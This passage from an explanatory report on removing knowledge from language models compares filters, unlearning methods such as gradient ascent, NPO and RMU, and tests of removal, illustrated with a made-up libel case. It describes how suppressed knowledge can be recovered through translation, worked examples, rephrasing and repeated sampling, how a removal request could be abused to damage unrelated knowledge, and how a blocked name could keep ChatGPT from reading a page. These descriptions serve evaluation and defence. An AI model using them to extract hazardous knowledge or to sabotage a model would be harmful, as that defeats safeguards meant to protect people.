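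Newer methods also make it faster to add a request. *CURaTE* (2026) stores a text embedding of each request and compares every incoming prompt with all of them, so a new request takes effect as soon as it is stored. Arguello, Pasquali and Barros (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, shift the model's activations instead of its input. They compared their method with 16 others on TOFU, and only theirs suppressed the memorised answers in every Llama model they tried without ruining the generated text. It still worked after ten successive requests and after quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and can undo unlearning done by changing the weights.

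### Output filters and blocked names

An output filter checks the finished answer and either shows or blocks it. Thaker and colleagues used a second model to check answers about TOFU authors for information about anyone on a list. With GPT-4 as the checker, the filter blocked 92 to 98% of the answers about forgotten authors and let through more than 99% of the correct answers about others. With Llama-2-7B as the checker and ten names on the list, it let through only 10% of the correct answers about others. Good filtering therefore requires running a second capable model on every answer.

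Blocking a name takes much less work. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (December 2024) listed five names that made ChatGPT break off with an error message. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed bribery but whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having gone to prison for it. He threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. Another was Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, who said the chatbot failed even when his name was the answer to a question that didn't mention it (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

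OpenAI has not explained why ChatGPT blocked most of the names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* dismisses Ars Technica's explanation as speculation, but suggests that one block was a response to a deletion request. The names caused no problems in OpenAI's developer API, so the filter protected people only from what ChatGPT wrote about them.

A name block also affects everyone who shares the name. Until early December 2024, ChatGPT couldn't write "David Mayer", a name that probably belongs to hundreds of people. A teacher with a student called David Mayer couldn't have used it to sort a class list. OpenAI lifted the block and said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Ars Technica points out that a website could also keep ChatGPT from reading its pages by adding a blocked name to them.

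Filters can be too crude to block a single false detail about a person. In an earlier case, ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong birth date for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identifies as Max Schrems, the founder of noyb. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about him. noyb filed a complaint asking the Austrian data protection authority to investigate, order OpenAI to disclose the data it held on him, and impose a fine.

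A more selective filter could remove birth dates from answers about Schrems and leave the rest. It would still miss an answer that gave his age, and it wouldn't supply the right date. noyb also argues that the duty of accuracy applies even to false data that a company keeps inside its system and never shows.

The French data protection authority, CNIL, is more willing to accept filters. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that CNIL allows robust output filters when retraining would be disproportionate. CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data over lists of people who complained. This is sensible because a rule against giving out anyone's home address protects people who never complained and still lets a teacher sort a class list. According to *CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, the company also has to show that its filter works.

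### When relevant prompts are rare

As with training data, a filter's precision falls when the subject is rare, and a forbidden subject may come up in very few prompts. Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 200 are about the forbidden subject. Its filter blocks 99% of those 200 and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest.

| | Relevant | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 198 | 4,999 | 5,197 |
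| Allowed | 2 | 994,801 | 994,803 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

The filter misses only two relevant prompts, but just 198 of the 5,197 prompts it blocks are relevant, a precision of about 4%. To make even half of its blocks correct, the provider would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.02%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the provider would need to test about 15,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm.

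Published methods are far from that level on exam questions. Pan and Wang's method, used as a separate filter on Qwen3-14B, refused 3.3% of MMLU questions, or about 33,000 in a million. Ordinary conversations probably contain fewer borderline questions, so the refusal rate there may be lower.

A second check on flagged prompts helps reduce unnecessary refusals. In tests with a Llama 3 model, a filter that only compared embeddings refused 5.0% of MMLU questions. Having the model also read the rules when a prompt was flagged reduced this to 3.1%. The average time per question rose only from 41 to 45 milliseconds, because most questions never reached the second check.

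### Do simple limits match unlearning?

Thaker and colleagues argue that researchers should compare any compute-intensive unlearning method with simple prompts and filters, because these can do about as well on standard benchmarks. For WMDP, they had Llama-2-7B read each question and judge whether it would suit a general college exam in biology or computer science. If not, they told the main model to give a random wrong answer. An output filter would not help here because the answer is a single letter. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

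| Method | WMDP biology | Virology | Computer security | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 52.4 | 65.0 | 58.1 |
| Instruction | 48.7 | 41.6 | 66.0 | 46.1 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 48.2 | 64.0 | 56.6 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 57.1 |

The filter preserved the neighbouring subjects much better than RMU, but it left far more of the hazardous biology accessible, so calling the two comparable was generous in this case. ECO and the method by Pan and Wang have since brought the biology score close to chance, which makes Thaker and colleagues' argument stronger now than when they made it.

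Prompts and filters may be enough for a hosted model, where people see only the outputs, if users ask plain questions and don't adapt them after a refusal. Thaker and colleagues assumed that users behave this way, which is realistic for someone curious about Velden but not for someone trying to build a weapon. Changing the weights may not offer much more protection. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites an evaluation in which Lucki and colleagues concluded that existing unlearning methods mainly obscure knowledge, much as safety training does.

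The results are better evidence that the benchmarks are weak. ECO leaves all the knowledge in the weights, yet it scores close to 25% on WMDP, and one version is almost indistinguishable from a retrained model on TOFU's statistical test. Since a method that removes nothing can score this well, the same scores can't show that another method has removed anything. On TOFU, even a search for author names caught 92 to 100% of the relevant cases with no false positives, because nearly every question names the author it is about. Thaker and colleagues call for measures that examine the weights directly.

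### When a limit is the right choice

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the instructions or filters, because neither is part of the weights. They can also leave out ECO's noise, which a separate program adds. Thaker and colleagues point out that even unlearning comes too late for personal data in a model whose weights are already public, because nobody can take back the earlier copies.

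A prompt or filter suits urgent cases on a hosted model because the provider can add one within minutes. It also suits disputed facts because the provider can remove it if, for example, a court later finds that an accusation was true. Knowledge removed by changing the weights may be hard to restore.

A prompt or filter is often the best remedy when a model invents a claim that has no source, as may have happened in the Holmen complaint. A general rule against accusing private people of crimes without a reliable source would also protect people the model hasn't yet accused. Unlearning could make the model invent more. In tests by Thaker and colleagues, fine-tuned models were more likely to invent answers about the forgotten subject, while prompted models refused more reliably.

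The provider should record the reason for each limit and test every new model with the limit switched off. Otherwise it won't know whether the new model still makes the accusation.

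## Unlearning by changing the model's weights

A prompt or filter leaves the accusation against Marta Velden in the model. Unlearning instead trains the model a little further so that the weights themselves change. Most methods minimise the sum of two losses:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, and the retain loss falls as it gets better at the retain set. The retain weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts. The developer chooses the two sets, the form of the forget loss, which model weights may change and when to stop.

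### Choosing what to forget and what to keep

Benchmarks supply a forget set, but a real request names only a person, a song or a book. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied how to get from such a request to training examples. They wanted models to stop reciting certain songs and books but still answer questions about them. Fragments of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in at least 147 documents of one training corpus. Its lyrics also appear in documents such as a Python file and a sandwich review.

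Jha and colleagues tried to suppress 50 works at a time in six models with 7 to 32 billion weights. When they built the forget set by searching a corpus for matching text, the number of passages the models could reproduce from the requested works fell by about 21% on average. The number from works that nobody had asked to remove fell by 23 to 26%. Training directly on the text of the requested works cut the number of passages from those works by 99.4%, but it also cut the number from other works by 86.3%. The researchers suspect that other works are affected because songs and books share phrases and sources.

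The result also depended on the unlearning method. In three of the models, one set of search results led to reductions of 10.5%, 32.8% or 98.2% with three different methods, and all three also affected the other works. A developer therefore can't judge a forget set separately from the method that will use it.

A forget set that includes more than the original text can help remove a whole subject. According to *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025), the forget set for the Harry Potter experiment had 3.1 million tokens and included generated discussions and blog posts as well as the books.

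Many researchers use general text for the retain set. For example, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) uses facts from Wikidata to preserve broad knowledge while removing hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. General text does little to preserve the facts closest to the target. In the Velden case, the retain set should also include the facts marked to keep in the investigator's specification.

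### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

The simplest forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, which gives gradient ascent. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -\,\ell(\text{forget text}) + \lambda\,\ell(\text{retain text}).$$

Ren and colleagues describe another common retain loss, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on the retain text have moved from the original model's. Minimising this loss keeps the model close to its old behaviour instead of teaching it the retain text more thoroughly.

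The following made-up example shows what the retain weight does. A model has only two weights. The forget text accuses Velden of theft, and the retain text says that she teaches chemistry. The gradient of the loss is (3, 1) for the forget text and (1, 2) for the retain text. A step of size 0.1 changes the weights by

$$0.1 \times \big[(3, 1) - \lambda\,(1, 2)\big].$$

Multiplying the change in each weight by the matching number in a loss's gradient, then adding the two results, gives an estimate of the effect on that loss.

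| Retain weight $\lambda$ | Change in the two weights | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30, +0.10 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | +0.25, 0 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| 1 | +0.20, −0.10 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.10, −0.30 | 0 | −0.50 |

Without a retain term, forgetting the accusation also damages the model's recall of her job, because the two texts rely partly on the same weights. With $\lambda = 1$ the model still recalls her job but forgets the accusation half as fast, and with $\lambda = 2$ it forgets neither.

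Now suppose the developer sets $\lambda$ to 0 and repeats the step, and the gradients stay the same. In six or seven steps, the loss on the accusation rises from about 0.5 to 6.9, its value before the model learned the accusation. If the loss on the retain text started at 2 per token, it is now above 5. After 20 steps it is 12, which is worse than the 10.4 the model would get by guessing evenly among 32,000 tokens.

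Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point, because the loss has no upper limit. It also pushes harder as the model forgets. If the model gives a token probability $p$, it pushes down the token's score with a force of $1-p$. This force is 0.38 when the probability of "thief" is 0.62, and almost 1 once the probability has fallen to 0.001. A fixed retain weight may only delay the damage. With $\lambda = 1$, a change that adds 10 to the forget loss and 5 to the retain loss still counts as an improvement.

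*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports this collapse on TOFU's invented authors. Each run made ten passes of gradient ascent over the forget set, so a larger set meant more training steps. The model's retained ability, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.596 after it unlearned 40 questions, 0.008 after 200 and 0.000 after 400. With gradient difference, it was 0.435 after 400.

### Negative preference optimisation

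Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as the model forgets. Preference training normally uses pairs of better and worse answers. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a version that uses only the worse ones, with the forget set supplying them. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability the original model gave it. The loss for that answer is

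$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right).$$

This loss can't fall below zero, so the training program can't keep lowering it without limit. Differentiating it shows that each NPO step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2\,r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}.$$

At the start $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so NPO begins as gradient ascent. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the answer has 20 tokens. Once every token's probability has fallen tenfold, $r = 10^{-20}$ and $w$ is about 0.02. Training then has little further effect on that answer, but it still strongly suppresses answers whose probability has fallen little. If $\beta$ is close to 0, $w$ stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent again, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

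NPO slows the damage but does not rule it out, because $w$ never quite reaches zero. A popular variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for answer length.

### Redirecting activations

The methods above work on the model's predictions. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, works on its activations partway through the layers. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, give its forget loss as

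$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2.$$

Here $M_\theta(x)$ is the activations on a forget text $x$ at a chosen layer, $u$ is a random vector, and $c$ sets its length. Training moves the activations on every forget text towards the same meaningless point, which leaves the later layers little information to use. A retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values. The forget loss is lowest when the activations reach the target, so RMU has a natural end point, which gradient ascent lacks.

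Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, has no fixed target. It turns the activations on harmful text away from the direction they had in the original model:

$$L_{\text{CB}} = \max\!\big(0,\ \cos(M_\theta(x),\, M_{\text{original}}(x))\big).$$

The loss is zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), the activations also often became much larger, although the training objective didn't reward this. The researchers could tell from the activations when a circuit breaker had been triggered. This is useful for monitoring, but someone with the weights could also use it to find out which subjects the developer targeted.

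Ren and colleagues classify both methods as suppression, but they classify gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal. These labels describe what a method is meant to do, and only testing can show whether it succeeds.

### Training on substitute answers

Instead of making an answer less likely, a developer can train the model to give another one. Eldan and Russinovich did this with Harry Potter:

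1. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it produced Harry Potter content more readily.
2. They compared the two models' scores for every possible next token. A token that scored higher in the copy was probably specific to the books.
3. They lowered the scores of those tokens to get a more generic prediction.
4. They had GPT-4 list names and expressions from the books with ordinary replacements, and used the replacements to produce further generic predictions.
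5. They fine-tuned the original model to give the generic predictions when it read the books.

If $v$ stands for a token's score before it becomes a probability, the third step is

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\max(0,\ v_{\text{copy}} - v_{\text{original}}).$$

Suppose "magic" scores 6 in the original model and 8 in the copy, and $\alpha$ is 5. Its new score is $6 - 5 \times 2 = -4$. If "the" scores 5 in the original and 4 in the copy, its score stays at 5. "The" is now the more likely continuation.

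The altered model produced fluent English with invented facts. Its output described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and listed a talking cat and a dragon as his two best friends. Such inventions are harmless when the subject is a fictional wizard, but with a real person the model could replace one false claim with another, so the substitute answers need checking.

The developer can instead fine-tune the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. This doesn't carry the risk of unbounded ascent, because it is ordinary training on a chosen answer. But it may teach the model little more than when to refuse. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models on invented biographies and then taught them to refuse questions about some of the people. When given the start of a biography instead of a question,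 the models still filled in the missing detail with at least 98% accuracy.

### Distilling the unlearned model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A developer can apply any of the unlearning methods above to a model and then use it as the teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on a large collection of text. If the teacher's predictions no longer show the unwanted knowledge, the student cannot learn it from them, even if some of it remains in the teacher's weights.

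Starting with a blank student would take a great deal of computation. Fan and colleagues describe a version by Lee and colleagues (2025) that takes less, in which the student is a partly noised model. The noise damages old knowledge of every kind, and distillation then restores what the teacher still displays. Adding less noise reduces the computation needed for this repair but may leave more of the unwanted knowledge.

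Lee and colleagues proposed this distillation step to make unlearning harder to reverse by retraining. It needs a long training run, so it suits a major release better than a single person's request. The student can also learn whatever the teacher failed to unlearn. For example, if the teacher still makes the accusation when asked in German, a student trained on German text can learn to make it too.

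### Which weights to change and when to stop

Training can change every weight or only some of them. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues use LoRA, with additional weights that make up about 0.2% of the total in a model with 7 billion weights. They tested this choice by using their method to unlearn the Harry Potter books. With LoRA the model scored 0.658 on the knowledge it was supposed to keep. When they changed all the weights, it scored 0.306. (Anyone can recover the original model by switching the additional weights off, so a developer who publishes the model has to merge them into the original weights first.)

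Quantisation can undo small changes to the weights. Fan and colleagues used NPO to unlearn the Harry Potter books, then stored each weight in only 4 bits. The model's score on the knowledge it was meant to forget rose from 2.10 to 30.30. On WMDP, the model unlearned with NPO scored 0.28 both before and after quantisation. Developers should therefore test the model in the form that users will run.

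Many experiments simply stop after a fixed number of steps. That is convenient, but some texts may then receive too much training and others too little. In BLADE, each token has its own stopping point. The forget loss for a token is

$$\max(0,\ \tau \log V - H),$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. The largest possible entropy is $\log V$, when every token is equally likely. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.7. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, training stops pushing once the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 1,400 equally likely tokens.

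Before each forgetting step, BLADE takes three repair steps on the retain set. If the retain loss exceeds a limit, BLADE raises the weight on that loss and then lowers it only slowly. These precautions weren't enough when gradient ascent replaced the bounded forget loss, and the Harry Potter model's score for retained knowledge dropped to 0.060.

### Comparing the methods

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues compared BLADE with other methods in OpenUnlearning, a shared software framework for testing unlearning methods. The table shows the results for a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights after unlearning 20 of TOFU's invented authors. The second column is the average probability the model gives to the correct answers about those authors. Training times are for a single H100 GPU. PDU is another method that adjusts its retain weight during training.

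| Method | Forgotten answers | Retained ability | Minutes | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained without the authors | 0.116 | 0.591 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.1 | 18.4 |
| Gradient difference | 0.047 | 0.435 | 2.2 | 23.6 |
| NPO | 0.213 | 0.393 | 5.9 | 29.2 |
| SimNPO | 0.842 | 0.597 | 4.1 | 24.7 |
| RMU | 0.106 | 0.572 | 1.6 | 25.4 |
| PDU | 0.004 | 0.592 | 2.0 | 20.9 |
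| BLADE | 0.009 | 0.593 | 12.8 | 12.2 |

BLADE and PDU made the model forget the targeted material almost completely, and they preserved more of its ability than the other methods that made it forget. BLADE took the longest but needed the least memory, which may matter more to a developer with modest hardware. This comparison comes from the paper that introduced BLADE, which used the framework's default settings for the older methods. SimNPO removed hardly anything with those settings, although Fan and colleagues ranked it best among the methods related to gradient ascent after tuning it for WMDP.

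A lower number in the second column isn't always better. A model never trained on facts about the authors would still give the right answers an average probability of 0.116, because some are easy to guess. That makes 0.116 the target under the retraining standard. RMU came closest to it, and BLADE and PDU removed too much.

The ranking of unlearning methods can change with the material being unlearned. On WMDP, Fan and colleagues found that NPO and RMU both lowered the score of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights to near chance (0.28 and 0.27). But the model scored 0.46 on the broad MMLU exam after NPO, compared with 0.60 after RMU. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the MMLU scores were closer (0.72 and 0.76), but the model solved none of a set of school maths problems after NPO, compared with 90% after RMU. A multiple-choice exam can miss this kind of damage because the model only has to pick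 a letter.

### Specifying only what to keep

Every method so far needs a list of what to forget. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026), the developer instead specifies only what the model should keep, and training removes the rest. The method is for models with a single job, such as answering medical questions.

The forget text comes from the model itself. The program lets the model write freely, on the assumption that its output reflects what it knows, and then makes that output less likely. At the same time it trains the model on the material to keep:

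$$L = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{retain}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

The first term is the average log-probability of text the model writes. It is lowest when every token is equally likely, so this form of forgetting has a limit. In this formula, a larger $\lambda$ means more forgetting.

The researchers tested a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights. They asked it harmful questions, first plainly and then inside jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The table shows how often it gave a harmful answer and its average score on four medical exams. Each question type had two test sets, so the table gives a range for each type.

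| Training | Medical exams | Plain harmful questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 7.0–8.8% | 51.1–52.5% |
| Medical data only | 38.2% | 16.0–19.4% | 48.6–52.6% |
| Medical data, plus unlearning of 40,000 harmful examples | 39.0% | 0% | 21.0–22.9% |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 36.1% | 0% | 0–0.3% |

Unlearning a list of harmful examples stopped the model from giving harmful answers to plain questions, but not to jailbreaks. Exclusive Unlearning stopped nearly all harmful answers to both and only slightly lowered medical exam scores. The model also answered real patients' questions about as well as one trained only on medical data.

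The method removes the model's abilities outside the subject it keeps, and Sasaki and colleagues accept that it doesn't suit general-purpose models. It also can't separate good from bad within that subject, so a medical model may still contain information about lethal drug combinations. Outside the subject, the model's predictions are nearly uniform, and a program detects this and shows a fixed refusal. Someone who runs the weights without this program would see incoherent text instead.

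### Side effects

The most common side effect is damage to nearby knowledge, such as the drop in virology scores after RMU. Unlearning can also damage a skill. When Krishnan and colleagues used gradient ascent on questions about some of their invented people, the model partly lost its general ability to answer questions. Its accuracy on questions about people outside both the forget and retain sets fell by 25%, while its ability to complete their biographies fell by only 10%.

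Unlearning can also make a model's answers garbled. When asked about a risk of virus synthesis, the NPO model tested by Fan and colleagues kept repeating "@nate", and the RMU model replied "it is not the way it is added by someone". If a chatbot writes normally about every teacher at Lindenhof School except Velden, users can guess that she asked for something to be removed. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues defend such output, which BLADE sometimes produces too, because obvious nonsense misleads nobody and a provider can replace it with "I don't know". That is a fair point about dangerous knowledge, but even a polite refusal can reveal that a private person made a request, whereas ordinary text about a little-known teacher would not.

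Providers keep receiving requests, and the damage from repeated unlearning can add up. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) found that earlier methods became brittle on models that had already been through unlearning. In the BLADE experiments, PDU had the best combined score for forgetting and retention on a set of BBC news articles, 0.58, but its score fell to 0.02 after two successive removals. BLADE stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 through four removals, though a provider may receive requests every week. It may be safer to collect requests, limit the accusations with a filter in the meantime, and unlearn them together from a saved copy of the original model. But larger batches can also cause collapse, and PDU failed when the forget set was four times as large.

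People can abuse removal requests, too. The bookkeeper in the Velden case could ask a developer to remove the true report of the conviction. Less obviously, someone could make a request that looks legitimate but is meant to damage the model's knowledge of something else. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is possible because a model can represent unrelated subjects in overlapping ways. A check limited to the requested subject would not detect the harm. The provider should verify who is asking and why, and test a fixed set of important subjects after every removal.

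### Why common facts are harder to remove

Krishnan and colleagues tested whether a fact's frequency in the training data affects unlearning. They trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as others, then used gradient ascent to unlearn where certain people worked. Accuracy on direct questions fell below 20% for both the common and the rare biographies. But when the models had to complete a sentence from a biography, their accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher for the common ones. The gap between answering questions and completing sentences grew with model size.

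A similar effect appeared with real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. When trained to unlearn the capitals of countries, the model forgot country-capital pairs that were rare in that data faster and more thoroughly than pairs at least 100 times as common.

Unlearning a well-known fact can do more damage than unlearning a passage the model saw once, partly because the model has learned the fact more strongly. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 5% to the next word of the passage and 95% to the next word of the fact. To lower both to 0.1%, training has to raise the loss by 3.9 for the passage and 6.9 for the fact. The larger increase takes more training steps, which makes damage to other knowledge in the same weights more likely.

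A fact is also harder to unlearn if it appears in many contexts. A passage seen once has essentially one cue, the words that come before it, and the forget set can contain exactly those words. The fact that Montreal is in Canada appears in news reports, addresses, hockey results and travel guides. Unlearning the answer to a direct question may not stop the model from recalling the fact in those other contexts. Even if a developer suppressed every direct statement of the fact, the model could still infer it from other information it has learned about the city. Preventing that inference would damage knowledge that nobody wanted to remove.

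A libel that ten newspapers retold in their own words is somewhere in between. The forget set should therefore contain various wordings from the investigator's specification, and the developer should hold out some wordings to test the result.

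## Testing removal by asking questions

After unlearning, someone has to check that the model no longer calls Marta Velden a thief. A regulator, an outside auditor or Velden herself can often test this only by sending the model text and reading its replies, which applies the output standard.

The tester should look for the association in several ways, because unlearning can fail in several ways.

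| Kind of question | Example | What a leak would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Who took the money from Lindenhof School?" | Unlearning failed even on an obvious wording |
| Rephrased | "Which member of staff emptied the school's account?" | Unlearning suppressed certain wordings, not the link |
| Another language | The direct question in German | The link survives in a language missing from the forget set |
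| Worked examples | Five answered questions on other subjects, then the direct question | The model had the answer but tended not to give it |
| Intermediate step | "Which subject does the person who took the money teach?" | The model still uses the link to work out other answers, here "chemistry" |
| Repeated sampling | The direct question 300 times | The accusation is no longer the likeliest answer but is still a possible one |

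The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the questions from the investigator's specification, including wordings that the developer did not use in unlearning.
2. Decide what counts as a leak before reading any answers.
3. Put every question to the original model, the unlearned model and, if there is one, a model that never trained on the material. If there isn't, ask the same questions about invented people.
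4. Sample many answers to each question, at the settings users get.
5. Count refusals and gibberish separately from wrong answers.

Many benchmarks decide whether an answer is a leak by counting the words it shares with the correct answer, which can cause errors in both directions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method marks "soccer" as wrong when the reference answer is "association football". On TOFU, the reference answers are whole sentences, so a false answer can score well by repeating most of the words. A language model can compare the meanings instead, but someone should check a sample of its judgments by hand.

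### Worked examples, rephrasing and translation

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They reported that adding five worked examples to the prompt or simply rephrasing it could raise an unlearned model's accuracy more than tenfold.

Both increases of that size came from translation, which they counted as rephrasing. After LLMU, a Llama 3 model answered 3.0% of the WMDP biology questions correctly in English and 37.4% in Hindi. On the cybersecurity questions, its accuracy rose from 1.0% in English to 17.8% in Farsi. The English scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing because the model usually gave no answer. When it answered a biology question in English, it was right 59.4% of the time, which implies that it answered only about 5% of them. In Hindi it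 answered about 77%, and those answers were right slightly less often. Translation therefore raised the scores mostly by getting the model to answer, using knowledge it still had after LLMU.

Worked examples had a smaller effect. On a broader set of biology questions, five answered college chemistry questions raised the same model's accuracy from 11.7% to 39.6%. The examples contained no biology, so they can't have supplied the answers. A tester therefore can't assume a low score means forgetting without checking how many questions the model answered.

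Later work shows that unlearning in one language often leaves gaps in others. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) covers 174 combinations of language and script. Unlearning in one combination blocked access to the target knowledge equally well in fewer than 20% of the others. The effect also depends on the direction, so a developer can't infer the result in one direction from a test of the other. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), unlearning in English with gradient difference left almost no access to the target knowledge in Bengali (a score of 0.009), but unlearning in Bengali left a score of 0.519 in English.

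However, adversarial questions in English can be a stronger test than translated questions. On TOFU, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) found much more leakage from adversarial English questions than from plain questions in other languages. This may be because the models had learned about the invented authors only from English text.

The tester can also ask in one language and request the answer in another. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that models answered much more accurately when they could reply in the language they had learned the facts in. A wrong answer in German may therefore mean only that the model can't express the fact in German.

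### Questions with an intermediate step

A model may fail to state a fact and still use it. Qian and colleagues give the example of Louis Joseph, whose country of citizenship was France. The tester asks on which continent he held citizenship, rather than in which country. To answer "Europe" by reasoning, the model has to recall France, which the question doesn't mention.

Their benchmark draws on facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. A language model combined the facts into questions, and other models checked that each question needed the intermediate step and had only one answer. The questions use six kinds of reasoning: following a chain of facts, applying a general rule, using another name for the same thing, finding what several things share, eliminating alternatives, and working backwards from a false consequence.

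The researchers tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The table gives results for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. Each number is the percentage of the original model's accuracy that unlearning removed, so a higher number means more forgetting.

| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Working backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
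| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

Attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important words in the forget set. The negative numbers mean the model answered those questions better after unlearning than before. Most earlier benchmarks with multi-step questions used only chains, which would have made gradient ascent look much more thorough than it was.

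Qian and colleagues then took the questions that each unlearned model got wrong and tried to recover the answers. Two of their three recovery methods, sampling answers at random and repeating the key words of the question, need only text. The third, quantisation, needs the weights. After gradient ascent on the Llama model, random sampling recovered the answers to 42.4% of the direct questions and 56.3% of the multi-step ones. Repeating key words recovered 51.9% and 62.5%. Across all the models and methods, the recovery rate was higher for multi-step questions in 40 of 54 comparisons.

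Some of that difference may come from guessing, since there are far fewer continents than countries. The benchmark compares each unlearned model with the original, not with a model that never learned the facts, so it can't distinguish a leak from a lucky guess. In Velden's case, the tester could ask the same indirect question about thefts at invented schools. If the model often answers "chemistry" there too, the same answer in Velden's case is only weak evidence of a leak.

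### Sampling more than one answer

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, but chatbots usually sample their answers at random. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared the two on the model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter. The knowledge appeared to be gone under greedy decoding, but random sampling still produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could not rule out a leak rate above 10%. They also sampled 1,024 answers to a TOFU question and found that pairs of unlearning methods with identical greedy results had very different spreads of answers.

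Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leakage grows with the number of answers, $k$. They sampled $n = 200$ answers per question. If $c$ of these leak, the chance that a random batch of $k$ contains at least one leak is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If two of 200 answers contain leaks, a batch of 50 drawn from them includes at least one leak about 44% of the time. Using all 200 answers gives a steadier estimate than drawing a single batch of 50.

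The table shows their results on TOFU for a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights. The score is the average chance that at least one answer implies the correct one, as judged by a separate model. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE is the researchers' method, which repeatedly samples the model's answers and adds the leaks to the forget set.

| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
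| Retrained without the forgotten authors | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The retrained model was never trained on the authors, yet with 128 tries per question it gave an answer that counted as correct for 62% of the questions. The target under the retraining standard is therefore about 0.62, not zero. Only the 0.123 by which NPO's score of 0.745 exceeds the retrained model's is evidence of remaining knowledge. RULE scores so far below the retrained model that it has probably taught the model to avoid the right answers. Such avoidance may be desirable for dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't show that the knowledge has been removed.

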